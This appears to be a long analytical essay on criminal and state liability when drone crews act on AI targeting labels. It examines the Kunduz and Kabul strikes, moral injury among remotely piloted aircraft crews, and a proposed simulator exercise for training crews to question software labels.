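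Suppose the crew fires at the pickup and kills three farm workers. The following versions differ in what the crew knew or did.

**The crew trusted the label in good faith.** They used the full ninety seconds, saw nothing that contradicted the label, and believed the three people were insurgents. They are not guilty of a war crime, because they made a mistake of fact, or of dereliction, because they took care. If the ground commander relied on the same label with as little reason to doubt it, the commander has the same defence. The state may still be liable if the force never tested the software at night, or tested it and did not tell the crew the results. If the maker hid a known fault, it would lose the protection of *Boyle*, although the bar on combat claims might still block a claim against it.

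A crew member may sincerely believe that every target is a fighter without having checked carefully. Bo recounts that one Israeli source told +972 Magazine he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, an AI targeting system, mostly to check that the target was male. Sincere belief is a defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but a poor defence to a charge of dereliction unless superiors set the pace, in which case a prosecutor would have more reason to look at the superiors.

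**The crew fired despite contrary video.** The infrared picture briefly showed the blade of a shovel. If the crew recognised the three people as farm workers and fired anyway, they committed a war crime. If they thought the three might be farm workers and fired without checking, they were reckless, which is enough for a war crime under the Galić judgment but not under Article 30. If automation bias kept them from registering what the screen showed, they were at most negligent. Dereliction is the most likely charge unless prosecutors can prove the crew knew the three were farm workers.

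Even a recklessness standard might not change that. In an earlier article, summarised by the Asser Institute, Bo argued that such a standard would often fail where people and machines work together, because working with the machine changes the conditions in which its operators think. The commander is probably not liable if the crew never mentioned the shovel. The Predator crew in Uruzgan similarly played down evidence. The state remains responsible for the crew's failure to verify the target. The maker can argue that the crew had better information than the software.

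The sensor operator might also notice the blade after launch, with ten seconds left to move the laser. Failing to act can be a crime when there is a duty to act, and the crew has a duty to suspend an attack on civilians. An operator who recognises the mistake and lets the missile continue can no longer plead mistake of fact. The Asser Institute describes a similar case from Bo's work, in which an autonomous weapon programmed to attack tanks attacks a bus full of civilians, and Bo asks whether failing to stop it is a war crime.

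Suppose a crew fires at night on three people because the software has labelled them "armed", and they turn out to be civilians. The crew had no other evidence and had read test results showing that 40 per cent of the software's night-time "armed" labels were wrong. This is the clearest case of recklessness, because the crew did not know the three were civilians but knew there was a large chance of it. A court could convict them of a war crime if it followed the Galić judgment, but probably not if it followed Article 30 of the Rome Statute. Dereliction of duty would be easy to prove. The state has plainly failed to take precautions, and the software's maker is well protected if it supplied the test results.

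A commander who has approved many such strikes is in a different position from a crew that carries out one. If each label has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label in ten strikes is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The commander can therefore be practically certain that the policy will hit unarmed people. A prosecutor could argue that those deaths "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The defence would answer that the commander meant every strike to hit fighters, and that the crime consists of directing an attack at civilians. No court had tried a war crime involving AI targeting when Bo wrote in 2025.

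When a commander overrules a crew's objection, the crew's legal position depends partly on the reason the commander gives. Suppose the operator says one of three people on the ground is holding a shovel, the pilot passes this on, and the commander orders the crew to fire. If the commander adds that a scout has seen rifles, the order is not clearly unlawful. The crew can reasonably assume the commander knows more than they do, so they have the defence of superior orders, and any liability is likely to fall on the commander. If the commander says only that the software gave a score of 0.87 and there is no time to argue, the crew have no reason to think the commander knows more, and the order is a much weaker excuse. If the crew are sure that all three people are farm workers and have said so, they must refuse.

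A recorded objection can hurt a crew that then fires. It shows that they tried to stop the strike, but it also proves that they had doubts. In 1921 a German court tried submariners who had fired on the lifeboats of the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*. The court placed the main guilt on their commander but still convicted them, with some allowance for the pressure of orders. Instead of declaring an order illegal, an RPA crew can take the less dramatic step of reporting that they cannot positively identify the target. Air Force rules then forbid them to release the weapon.

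### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes show how such cases end in practice. The official public summaries of both blame people and procedures, and neither mentions AI.

On 3 October 2015 a gunship crew fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, believing it to be a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, describes the sequence of events in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The charity had supplied the correct coordinates, which were on the no-strike list, but the crew did not have ready access to the list in flight. The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. Hospital staff began alerting American officials at about 2:19, but the ground commander did not halt the attack until about 2:38.

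On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American forces tracked Zemari Ahmadi's Toyota for eight hours and hit it with a drone strike. They had mistaken his water cans for explosives. Ahmadi worked for a California-based aid group, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport, and American forces had intelligence warnings of another attack.

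| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | AC-130U gunship, crew on board | Drone |
| Deaths | At least 30 by the military's count, 42 by the charity's | 10 civilians, including 7 children |
| Breach of the law of armed conflict | Yes, by some personnel | None found |
| Crime | No war crime found | No criminal negligence found |
| Action against individuals | 16 people disciplined, no courts-martial | None |

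In the Kunduz case, CENTCOM (2016) argued that the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Human Rights Watch had written to the defense secretary four months earlier that reckless violations count too, so the legal dispute over recklessness affected how each side described the strike. General John Campbell, the commander in Afghanistan, punished the twelve people in Devitt's account, and special operations commanders dealt with the other four. A reprimand can limit an officer's career, and three aircrew members also faced reviews of their flight certification. *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime* (Eckel, 2016) reports that none of the sixteen faced a court-martial. The military made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

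Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the Kabul strike. According to the Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he found no violation of law, but he did find execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs). Video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but Said concluded that nobody had noticed the child, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. A spokesman confirmed at a Pentagon briefing that December that two senior generals had reviewed Said's findings and recommended no punishments, and that the defense secretary had called for none. Ahmadi's family was still waiting for a promised payment.

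The Kunduz strike broke the law and the Kabul strike did not, though the size of the errors does not explain the difference. In Kunduz, the crew attacked a building that was already on a no-strike list, so there was a clear record of what the force should have known. Such a record rarely exists when a person is misidentified. The Kabul team had eight hours to find out who Ahmadi was, but Said judged their conclusion reasonable given the intelligence they had and the threat to the airport.

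Outsiders cannot check Said's judgment because his full report is classified. According to a later New York Times investigation quoted by Common Dreams, analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. Two days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still called it "a righteous strike". The newspaper had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages of a separate, unfinished inquiry, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

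### Why prosecutions are rare

Most strikes that kill civilians probably do so unintentionally, and prosecutors find it hard to prove intent in the rest. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller concludes that AI need not make matters worse. The law already leaves soldiers' honest mistakes unpunished, so in his view an accountability gap matters only if AI widens it. Bo replies that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with those of machines, and that the existing gap is not inevitable. Some strikes described as mistakes can result from failures that an organisation keeps repeating.

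Sharing the work also makes it easier for everyone to feel innocent. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe staff blaming a commander for pressing them to estimate low casualties, and the commander blaming the staff's information. With AI, both can also blame the software.

Armed forces usually investigate themselves, and the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry into Kunduz. They also decide whom to count as a civilian, and if they do not count the dead as civilians, they have no reason to look for a crime. Turse (2026) reports in *Total Whitewash* that the Pentagon's unreleased account of its 2025 operations lists no civilian deaths in the boat strikes, which killed more than 120 people that year. Officials who described the document to Turse said it acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in Yemen, where the Yemen Data Project had counted at least 238.

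### What system logs could prove

A ground station could record the video, the radio calls, every label with its score, and every button the crew pressed. In the pickup case, this log would show how long the crew looked, whether they switched cameras, whether the shovel was visible before launch, and whether anyone mentioned it.

A log cannot show what a person noticed. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the 2021 Kabul drone strike, accepted that nobody had seen the child, even though the child was visible on the video. That conclusion would have been much harder to reach if software had drawn a box round the child and someone had clicked to dismiss it. AI could therefore make some claims of good faith easier to disprove, if the system records what the crew did with each alert.

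Investigators could learn more about a commander's role from the logs of many strikes. Hundreds of wrong labels at night would help to show what the commander should have known, and hundreds of approvals at 20 seconds each would help to show what pace the commander had accepted. Investigators could also run the same version of the software on the same footage with the shovel removed, to see whether the label changed. Bo warns that some AI methods are so opaque that proving causation may be impossible, but this test would at least show whether the shovel triggered the label. Investigators would need the original software and footage, which the armed forces control and can classify.

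### Proposals for reform

Under one proposal, recklessness would be enough to convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians. Bo expects the law to move towards judging users by the risks they could foresee and understand, and towards punishing people for failing to supervise a system or stop an attack. This could make a crew liable for firing on the basis of labels it knew to be unreliable. Cox objects that a recklessness standard would treat many accidents as some of the gravest violations of international law, which any capable state could then prosecute.

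A recklessness rule could also lead to charges against the wrong people. Bo notes that in aviation, responsibility stayed with pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. Prosecutors would find it easiest to charge the crew, whose voices and button presses are recorded. But there may be a stronger case that the officers who chose the software were reckless, because they had months to read the test reports.

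Devitt's advance control directive would help identify those officers, because they would have to sign off on the risks before anyone used the system. Devitt leaves its legal form to lawyers. JURIST's *AI-Enabled Drones, State Responsibility, and the Rule of Law*, a commentary by the law student Surya Simran Vudathu, calls for a new protocol to the UN weapons convention that would require human oversight and an investigation after each strike. It also proposes a UN panel to review whether states comply. An outside investigator might have questioned Said's finding on Kabul, but only with access to the classified report.

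Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, proposes "war torts", claims that would make states pay for the civilian harm they cause in war whether or not they broke the law. These claims would matter most when the crew trusted the label in good faith and nobody committed a crime. The farm workers' families would receive compensation without proving what the crew was thinking, and the state would have a financial reason to find out why the label was wrong. States would first have to agree to the scheme, and those that launch the most strikes would have the most to pay.

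## Training crews for these duties and their moral weight

Crew members with demanding legal duties may be very young. American sensor operators often enlist straight from high school, some at 17. Within a few years, one of them may have to question a label the software has applied, notice something nobody else can see, and help stop an attack that a commander wants. An air force has to teach them the rules and how their software fails, and help them develop the character to act on that knowledge.

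Crews need legal knowledge, an understanding of the detector's faults, and character, and training in one does not teach the others. A sensor operator may know that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and that the detector confuses long tools with rifles at night. The operator may still not mention that a reported rifle could be a shovel, because the pilot is ready and the commander is impatient. Character here means settled habits of noticing, caring and speaking up. Instructors can teach rules in a classroom and explain a detector's faults with examples of its errors, but crews need practice to form these habits.

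People other than crews also need this education. Coffey (2021), in *Ethics*, proposed role-specific ethics teaching for seven groups who work with military AI, including designers, end users and tactical leaders. In the pickup case, a course for crews alone would leave out the ground commander, who has to recognise a serious objection when it comes over the radio.

### What crews learn now

All American and British crews learn some of the law of armed conflict. Article 83 of Additional Protocol I requires states to include it in military instruction, and Pentagon policy requires law-of-war training suited to each person's duties.

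Much less public information exists on what crews learn about AI. American and British policy both call for training, but neither shows whether a sensor operator has ever practised with software that gave wrong answers, for how long, or what counted as a pass. The American directive, including its training rule, also does not cover software that only recommends targets, which is the kind of AI a Reaper crew is most likely to depend on. The two air forces could fill most of the gap in public information by publishing course outlines and pass rates.

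Some training deals directly with killing. At Creech, the US Air Force has a Human Performance Team of psychologists, physiologists and chaplains with the security clearances to discuss missions. The team gives talks on the psychology of killing, which cover just war theory and the reasons for strikes. Units often request these talks when crews change over, but they have not been compulsory. In Britain, RAF wing commander Woolley found no formal programme of such discussions in basic, trade or operational training. Her evidence goes up to 2024, so the RAF may have changed its courses since.

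### Why crews are at risk of moral injury

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. Brett Litz, a psychologist, emphasises the act itself and the guilt or shame that follows. Jonathan Shay, who studied Vietnam veterans, emphasises betrayal by someone in authority when the stakes are high. A sensor operator who helped kill three farm workers might experience both, feeling guilty at once and betrayed a month later on learning that headquarters had known the software performed poorly at night.

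Doctors understand post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) mainly as a reaction to fear. Its symptoms include flashbacks and avoidance of anything that recalls the event. A crew in Nevada has little reason to fear for its life, but it may still have killed the wrong person. Woolley warns that doctors who see only PTSD or depression may relieve the symptoms without ever dealing with the guilt.

Explanations of why RPA crews are vulnerable usually start with what they see through the camera. A crew may watch a man for days, see him with his children, kill him, and then keep watching as his family comes for the body. A few hours later they are at home, where they are not allowed to explain their day because the work is secret. RPA crews often lack the company and the distance from family life that soldiers have when they deploy together, and crews at RAF Waddington also pass protesters at the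 gate. Some soldiers regard killing without sharing any of the risk as close to murder.

Interviews with crews support only part of this explanation. Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown both the Predator and the Reaper, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from thirteen squadrons, all of whom had killed by remote control. Those who had tracked a target for a long time before the strike reacted much like those who had not. High-definition video made no measurable difference either. The strongest reactions followed missions in which friendly troops were in danger or the strike harmed or nearly harmed civilians.

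Sensor operators reported more negative reactions than pilots, and people who had joined the RPA force directly or had never deployed reported more than experienced aircrew. People who felt psychologically unprepared to kill were more likely to react badly to their first kill. Crews in squadrons that did not usually socialise after a mission were over three times as likely to report negative emotions after a first strike. However, squadrons that socialise may also have better leaders or easier missions, which could explain some of the difference.

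About 4 per cent of the 111 people Campo interviewed had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of them had tried to hide this from their superiors. That is only four or five people, but a force that depends on crews to stop bad attacks should worry if someone who declines to fire feels a need to hide it. The interviews probably missed people who had left the squadrons in distress, and some of those still serving may have held back when talking to a fellow officer.

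### How common the distress is

The largest survey that Woolley cites covered 1,094 American RPA aircrew. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found high emotional distress in 10.72 per cent of them (about 117 people) and high levels of PTSD symptoms in 1.57 per cent (about 17). The PTSD figure was lower than is typical in the armed forces. The distressed crew members reported anger, anxiety, poor sleep, trouble with colleagues and heavier drinking. The researchers did not ask about guilt, shame or experience of killing, so the results cannot show how much of the distress was moral injury, and shift work could explain some of it.

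Woolley estimates the rate of moral injury from a study of 90 US Marines, in which it appeared to be about five times as common as PTSD. Applying that ratio to an Australian estimate that 8 to 12 per cent of serving personnel have PTSD gives a moral injury rate of 40 to 60 per cent. Woolley suggests that the British rate could be as high, but bases this on an estimate of all mental illness rather than PTSD alone. Applying the same ratio to the crews Chappelle studied gives about 8 per cent. Because its results range from 8 to 60 per cent, the method is too weak to use in planning a health service, and there is not yet a reliable rate for RPA crews.

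In 2017 senior RAF doctors found no more diagnosed mental illness in the medical records of RPA operators than in those of the rest of the armed forces. But operators and their families described more drinking, tiredness and unstable moods just before and after strikes. The records may understate the problem, because aircrew avoid doctors who could stop them from flying.

### Woolley's case against the RAF

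Woolley argues that the RAF does too little to prepare its RPA crews to kill and to live with it afterwards. Screening recruits would not solve the problem, since known risk factors predict PTSD poorly. The US military tried using personality tests to exclude people in the Second World War and ran short of recruits. Many of the people it rejected later joined up and coped. The RAF therefore has to prepare people after they join.

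Any RAF crew that strikes a human target must afterwards go through Trauma Risk Management, a structured conversation led by colleagues. The RAF has also had a wellbeing supervisor with its Reaper crews since 2017. Woolley wants much more done before a strike, with crews starting to discuss killing early in their careers and returning to the subject regularly. She would also add a moral injury questionnaire to the annual aircrew medical, give wellbeing advisers security clearances, and send some crews to bases nearer the fighting so that they live among others on the same operation.

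In Campo's interviews, crews who felt unprepared reacted worse, but this does not show that a course would have prepared them. Woolley refers in her conclusion to strategies "proven to protect" against moral injury, yet in her chapter on prevention she calls for research into whether early discussion works. The evidence for treatment is slightly better. In a trial with 44 marines, a therapy that includes confronting the event and seeking forgiveness reduced shame and other symptoms. Australia's armed forces have trained 250 chaplains in a related programme, but Woolley found no results for the people they treated.

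Woolley proposes reminding crews before a mission that the chain of command and the service are accountable for the killing, so that individuals feel less of the burden. This could make crews worse at their duties. Superiors do bear much of the responsibility, and crews should know that, but the sensor operator is still responsible for reporting a shovel. A briefing on what the crew is and is not accountable for would be more honest than a general reassurance.

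Woolley assumes that RAF strikes are lawful and ethical, so she expects that moral objections raised before a strike will seldom change the outcome. She sees their main value in the conversations they make possible afterwards. But when crews rely on software that sometimes labels farm workers "armed", an objection before the strike may save lives.

She argues that some moral injury is a sign of health, because a force that killed without suffering any would probably have become callous. She is right that killing should trouble people, but a crew member can feel grief and regret without lasting harm, and an air force can try to prevent that harm without discouraging those feelings.

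### Would AI make the burden lighter?

AI could spare crews some distress if it reduced mistakes, since Campo found some of the strongest reactions after harm or near-harm to civilians. A detector that spotted a child near the aim point might prevent both harm to the child and distress to the crew. Software that assembled all the evidence against a target would also shorten the days crews spend watching, but if Campo is right about the effect of long tracking, this would make little difference to how they feel.

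An increase in the number of strikes could cancel out the benefit of greater accuracy. A crew that carries out ten strikes a year and gets one in ten wrong makes an average of one mistaken strike a year. If AI halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, the average rises to 1.5 mistaken strikes a year.

AI could also give operators new reasons to feel guilty. Hurley suggests that they may feel responsible for something a machine did, and that handing too much to software could cause moral injury. An operator might find "I trusted it" harder to forgive than "I misjudged him". Others might feel less guilt because they can blame the software. The laboratory finding that people feel somewhat less responsible when they have AI advice supports this possibility, but the participants had not killed anyone.

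All of this is conjecture, because neither Campo's interviews nor Chappelle's survey compared crews who used AI with crews who did not, and Hurley offers no data. An air force could test this by asking crews the same questions before and after a new system arrives, and again some months after their first strike with it.

### Whether automation erodes moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns of a gradual danger in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She follows Aristotle in treating good moral judgment as a skill that people acquire through practice, by facing real situations, responding, seeing what follows and correcting themselves. If machines take over those situations, fewer people will develop the skill, and those who have it may lose it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling, by analogy with craft workers whose skills disappeared when machines took over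 their work.

A crew that receives targets from software with the case already made will have fewer chances to notice that a suspicion was wrong. After some years, the squadron may have nobody who has ever built such a case from scratch, and so nobody well placed to recognize when the software has built a bad one. The rules would still require human approval, but the people giving it would lack much of the skill that made it valuable.

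Vallor's argument about deskilling assumes that the old practice taught good judgment, which is doubtful. The Predator crew at Uruzgan had no AI software and had hours to observe the convoy, yet they played down the signs of civilians. Practice can also reinforce people's habit of seeing what they expect. Vallor does not claim that deskilling is inevitable, and accepts that technology can also build moral skill if people design and use it for that purpose.

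Simulators are the obvious way to give crews practice at catching the software's errors. Suppose a crew considers twenty possible strikes a year, using software that mislabels one target in twenty. The crew will see about one wrong label a year, and may never learn that it was wrong. A simulator can present six wrong labels in an afternoon and show the crew the correct label each time. It also lets the crew make mistakes without harming anyone.

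Hurley considers simulators necessary but not enough. He is responding to Air Force officials who told Congress in 2024 that training with the new drone wingmen would be virtual, which would save on flying and maintenance. Hurley wants the drones to fly with their human pilots in training, because real weather, faults and unexpected machine behaviour expose limits that a simulation may not reveal. He also wants operators to rehearse the decisions that planners leave to them.

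His objection is weaker for RPA crews, who already work in front of screens. A simulator can copy a ground station far more closely than it can copy a fighter cockpit. But someone still chooses the simulator's software and video, so crews need to practise with the detector they will actually use, on recordings from recent missions. They need to practise again after each major update, because the software may have different faults.

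### Ten seconds to divert a missile

In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) used a simple simulator to study the kind of choice that comes after launch. They tested 172 American students and 75 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. The task was adapted from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one.

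In the military version, participants flew an aircraft with a joystick in a world built from the video game *Half-Life 2*. After the simulation fired a missile at five suspected terrorists, participants learned by radio that the five were friendly soldiers whom intelligence had misidentified. They had ten seconds to press a button that would divert the missile and kill one other person instead. In successive missions, that person was a peer, a commander and a member of the participant's family. Other participants faced a similar choice involving water missiles and firefighters, or a harmless one about whom to photograph.

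Most participants diverted the missile when the one person who would be sacrificed was a peer. As that person became more important to them, fewer diverted it, and those who still did took longer to decide, even though the number of lives at stake stayed the same. Students were more willing to sacrifice the family member in the firefighting story than in the military one, but cadets made no clear distinction between the two. People who usually diverted the missile tended to give general moral reasons, such as the greater good, while the others tended to mention who the one person was.

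Christen and colleagues found few differences between cadets and students, which suggests that early military education had not greatly changed how people made such choices. The comparison is weak because only 22 cadets did the military version. The participants were not serving crews, and the study did not involve AI.

The experiment is useful for training because it shows that a modest simulator can produce hard choices within seconds and record both the decision and the reasons for it. It also suggests that people weigh lives differently depending on their ties to them. A crew hears its own troops over the radio, but the three people beside the pickup are strangers, and instructors could ask how far that affected the crew's judgment. Participants in the experiment could choose only between killing five people and killing one. A training exercise should remove that restriction, because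 a real crew should look first for empty ground.

### Orders and the feeling of acting

People are more likely to stop an attack if they experience their actions as their own. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) tested whether military life weakens that experience. Participants in Belgium worked in pairs and could earn a little money by giving each other painful electric shocks. In some rounds they chose freely whether to give a shock, and in others an experimenter told them what to do. The researchers measured the sense of agency with time estimates, as in the Belgian drone experiments.

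Civilian students had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. First-year officer cadets had a similarly low sense of agency in both conditions. In a further study of 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates, the privates resembled the junior cadets, while the senior cadets, who had about five years of officer training, resembled the civilians.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that following orders weakens the sense of agency and that training people to be accountable may restore it. If so, this matters for American Reaper crews, in which the pilot is an officer and the sensor operator is enlisted. The sensor operator watches the target most closely but may have had the least training in answering for decisions. Applying a finding about Belgian privates to American sensor operators is a large extrapolation, but an air force could easily test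 it.

The study cannot show that training caused the differences, because the researchers compared different people at one point in time instead of following the same people for years. Senior cadets also had university degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. The first group of junior cadets had only just started at the academy, which left little time for military life to change them. The researchers found no personality trait that explained the result. Cadets who later left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, so the loss of students with a weaker sense of agency probably does not explain the seniors' result.

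Hardly anyone refused an order in that study, but many people did in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025). An experimenter told 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians, each lying in a brain scanner, to shock a stranger's hand in 80 of 120 rounds. They earned five cents per shock. In one part of the experiment, 62 per cent of the cadets and 75 per cent of the civilians refused at least a tenth of these orders. Six cadets refused more than nine in ten. Five civilians, but no cadets, regularly gave shocks that nobody had ordered.

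Cadets with a stronger sense of agency refused more often, as did those who reported more guilt and responsibility. These links are moderate, and they do not show that strengthening someone's sense of agency would lead that person to refuse. Cadets may have refused less often than civilians because their shocks raised money for charity, rather than because they were more obedient. Civilians kept the money, but cadets were not allowed to, so theirs went to a charity of their choice.

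In preliminary tests by Tricoche and colleagues, nobody refused orders, apparently because participants thought refusal would spoil the research. The researchers then told participants explicitly that they did not have to follow the orders. This instruction may be the study's most useful detail for training crews, who may also know that they can refuse an unlawful order but assume that nobody really wants them to. A commander who says before the mission, "Tell me if you cannot identify them," may do more to encourage crews to speak up than another lecture on the law.

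### Trials of ethics training

Armed forces have taught ethics for a long time but have seldom measured the results. The best-known attempt to do so was in Iraq, where a US Army brigade of about 3,500 soldiers received battlefield ethics training in the winter of 2007–08. Leaders showed film clips to their own soldiers and discussed the clips with them. Christopher Warner and colleagues reported the outcome in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), using anonymous surveys from before the training and about three months after it.

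After the training, the share of soldiers reporting unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent, though this still left about four in ten who would not say they were willing. These are large changes after a fairly short programme, and they concern conduct in a real war. But the study had no untrained brigade for comparison and relied on soldiers' reports about themselves. Combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a calmer few months could account for part of the improvement.

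*Developing Moral Decision-Making Competence* (2011), a Swiss study by Stefan Seiler and colleagues that included a comparison group, found that a one-week military course improved participants' moral decision-making. The result is encouraging, but reasoning well on a course is easier than objecting over the radio while troops are in danger.

Neither programme taught people to question software. Together they support holding active discussions led by the soldiers' own superiors and testing what crews do as well as what they say they would do.

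### An exercise built on the pickup

Instructors can turn the pickup case into such a test. A pilot and a sensor operator sit in a simulator with the detector they use on missions, and an experienced officer plays the ground commander. Before starting, the crew reads a short test report saying that the detector's labels are right about 70 per cent of the time in these conditions. In each run they see a night-time infrared picture of people beside a pickup, with a label for those people, and have ninety seconds to decide. A full set of 40 runs takes one hour of decision time, which instructors would spread over several days.

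| People beside the pickup | Label | Runs | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters with rifles | "Armed", correct | 12 | Confirm the target, then strike |
| Farm workers with tools | "Armed", false | 6 | Hold fire and report the doubt |
| Herders with rifles | "Armed", correct | 6 | Hold fire, because herders may carry rifles too |
| Farm workers with tools | "Unarmed", correct | 10 | Hold fire |
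| Fighters with rifles | "Unarmed", false | 6 | Report the rifles and look further |

A crew that fires on every "armed" label will make 24 strikes and kill civilians in 12 of them, although the label is wrong in only six. In most runs, the crew can find further evidence if it looks, such as a shovel blade visible on the other camera, goats at the edge of the picture, or men taking up firing positions facing the patrol. In two of the runs with falsely labelled farm workers, no view settles the question, and the right answer is to report that the crew cannot identify the target.

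The commander presses for a strike in half of the runs of each kind. Sometimes he has new evidence, such as a scout who has seen the men fire, and sometimes he only repeats that his troops are exposed and asks what is taking so long. A good crew should respond to the evidence without giving in to his impatience. Telling only some crews beforehand that the commander wants to hear their doubts would show whether saying so makes a difference. Real ground commanders should take turns in the role because they need practice hearing objections.

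The number and timing of false labels should be unpredictable. If every session has the same number, crews will learn to look for the planted error instead of examining what the camera shows. Instructors could run some sessions with no errors and, in others, insert one after thirty correct labels, when attention has started to drift. They could also vary the software's accuracy between sessions and give the crew a new test report each time, so that crews learn to match their trust to the evidence.

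The debrief starts before the crew learns who the people in the exercise were. The pilot, the sensor operator and the commander each write down what they saw, how sure they were and why they acted as they did, because knowing the result first would distort their memory of their reasons. The discussion can then move from what they perceived to how they reasoned to what they did, the order Hurley describes pilots using to review their own mistakes. A crew should fail the run if it fired without looking, even if it happened to hit fighters, and pass if it made every check it could but was still deceived.

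After a simulated strike that kills three farm workers, instructors should keep the crew together for a while with the squadron commander present, because Campo linked both the company of others and leadership to how crews coped with a real strike. The crew should feel uncomfortable, and instructors who treat that discomfort as weakness will teach crews to hide it.

The most important results are how often the crew fires on people it may not attack, and how often it fails to strike fighters who threaten friendly troops. Instructors have to report both, because a crew that never fires will never hit the wrong person. If 12 lawful and 12 unlawful cases are all labelled "armed", a crew that strikes in 10 of the lawful cases and two of the unlawful ones is telling them apart. The simulator can also record when the crew first switched cameras, and whether the sensor operator's written doubts reached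 the commander. Comparing runs with and without the commander's impatience shows how much pressure alone changes the decision.

An air force could test whether the exercise works by randomly assigning 20 crews to take it and another 20 to attend ordinary lectures for the same number of hours. Six months later, all 40 would take a new test with different places, objects and software faults. Suppose the lecture group then fires in 30 per cent of the cases labelled "armed" in which firing would be unlawful, and the exercise group in 15 per cent. With 12 such cases per crew, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 percentage points if every decision is independent. With only five crews in each group, it would be about 15 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Decisions by the same crew will resemble one another, so the true margins would be wider.

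The exercise would have worked if the trained crews made fewer unlawful strikes, still struck nearly as many lawful targets, and passed on more of their doubts. It would have failed if, for example, they improved only on pickups at night, distrusted every label, or wrote excellent reasons and then gave in to the commander anyway. Researchers should also ask both groups about guilt, sleep and felt responsibility after real missions. If the trained crews make better decisions but suffer more afterwards, the air force will owe them more care and should not respond by teaching them to feel less responsible.
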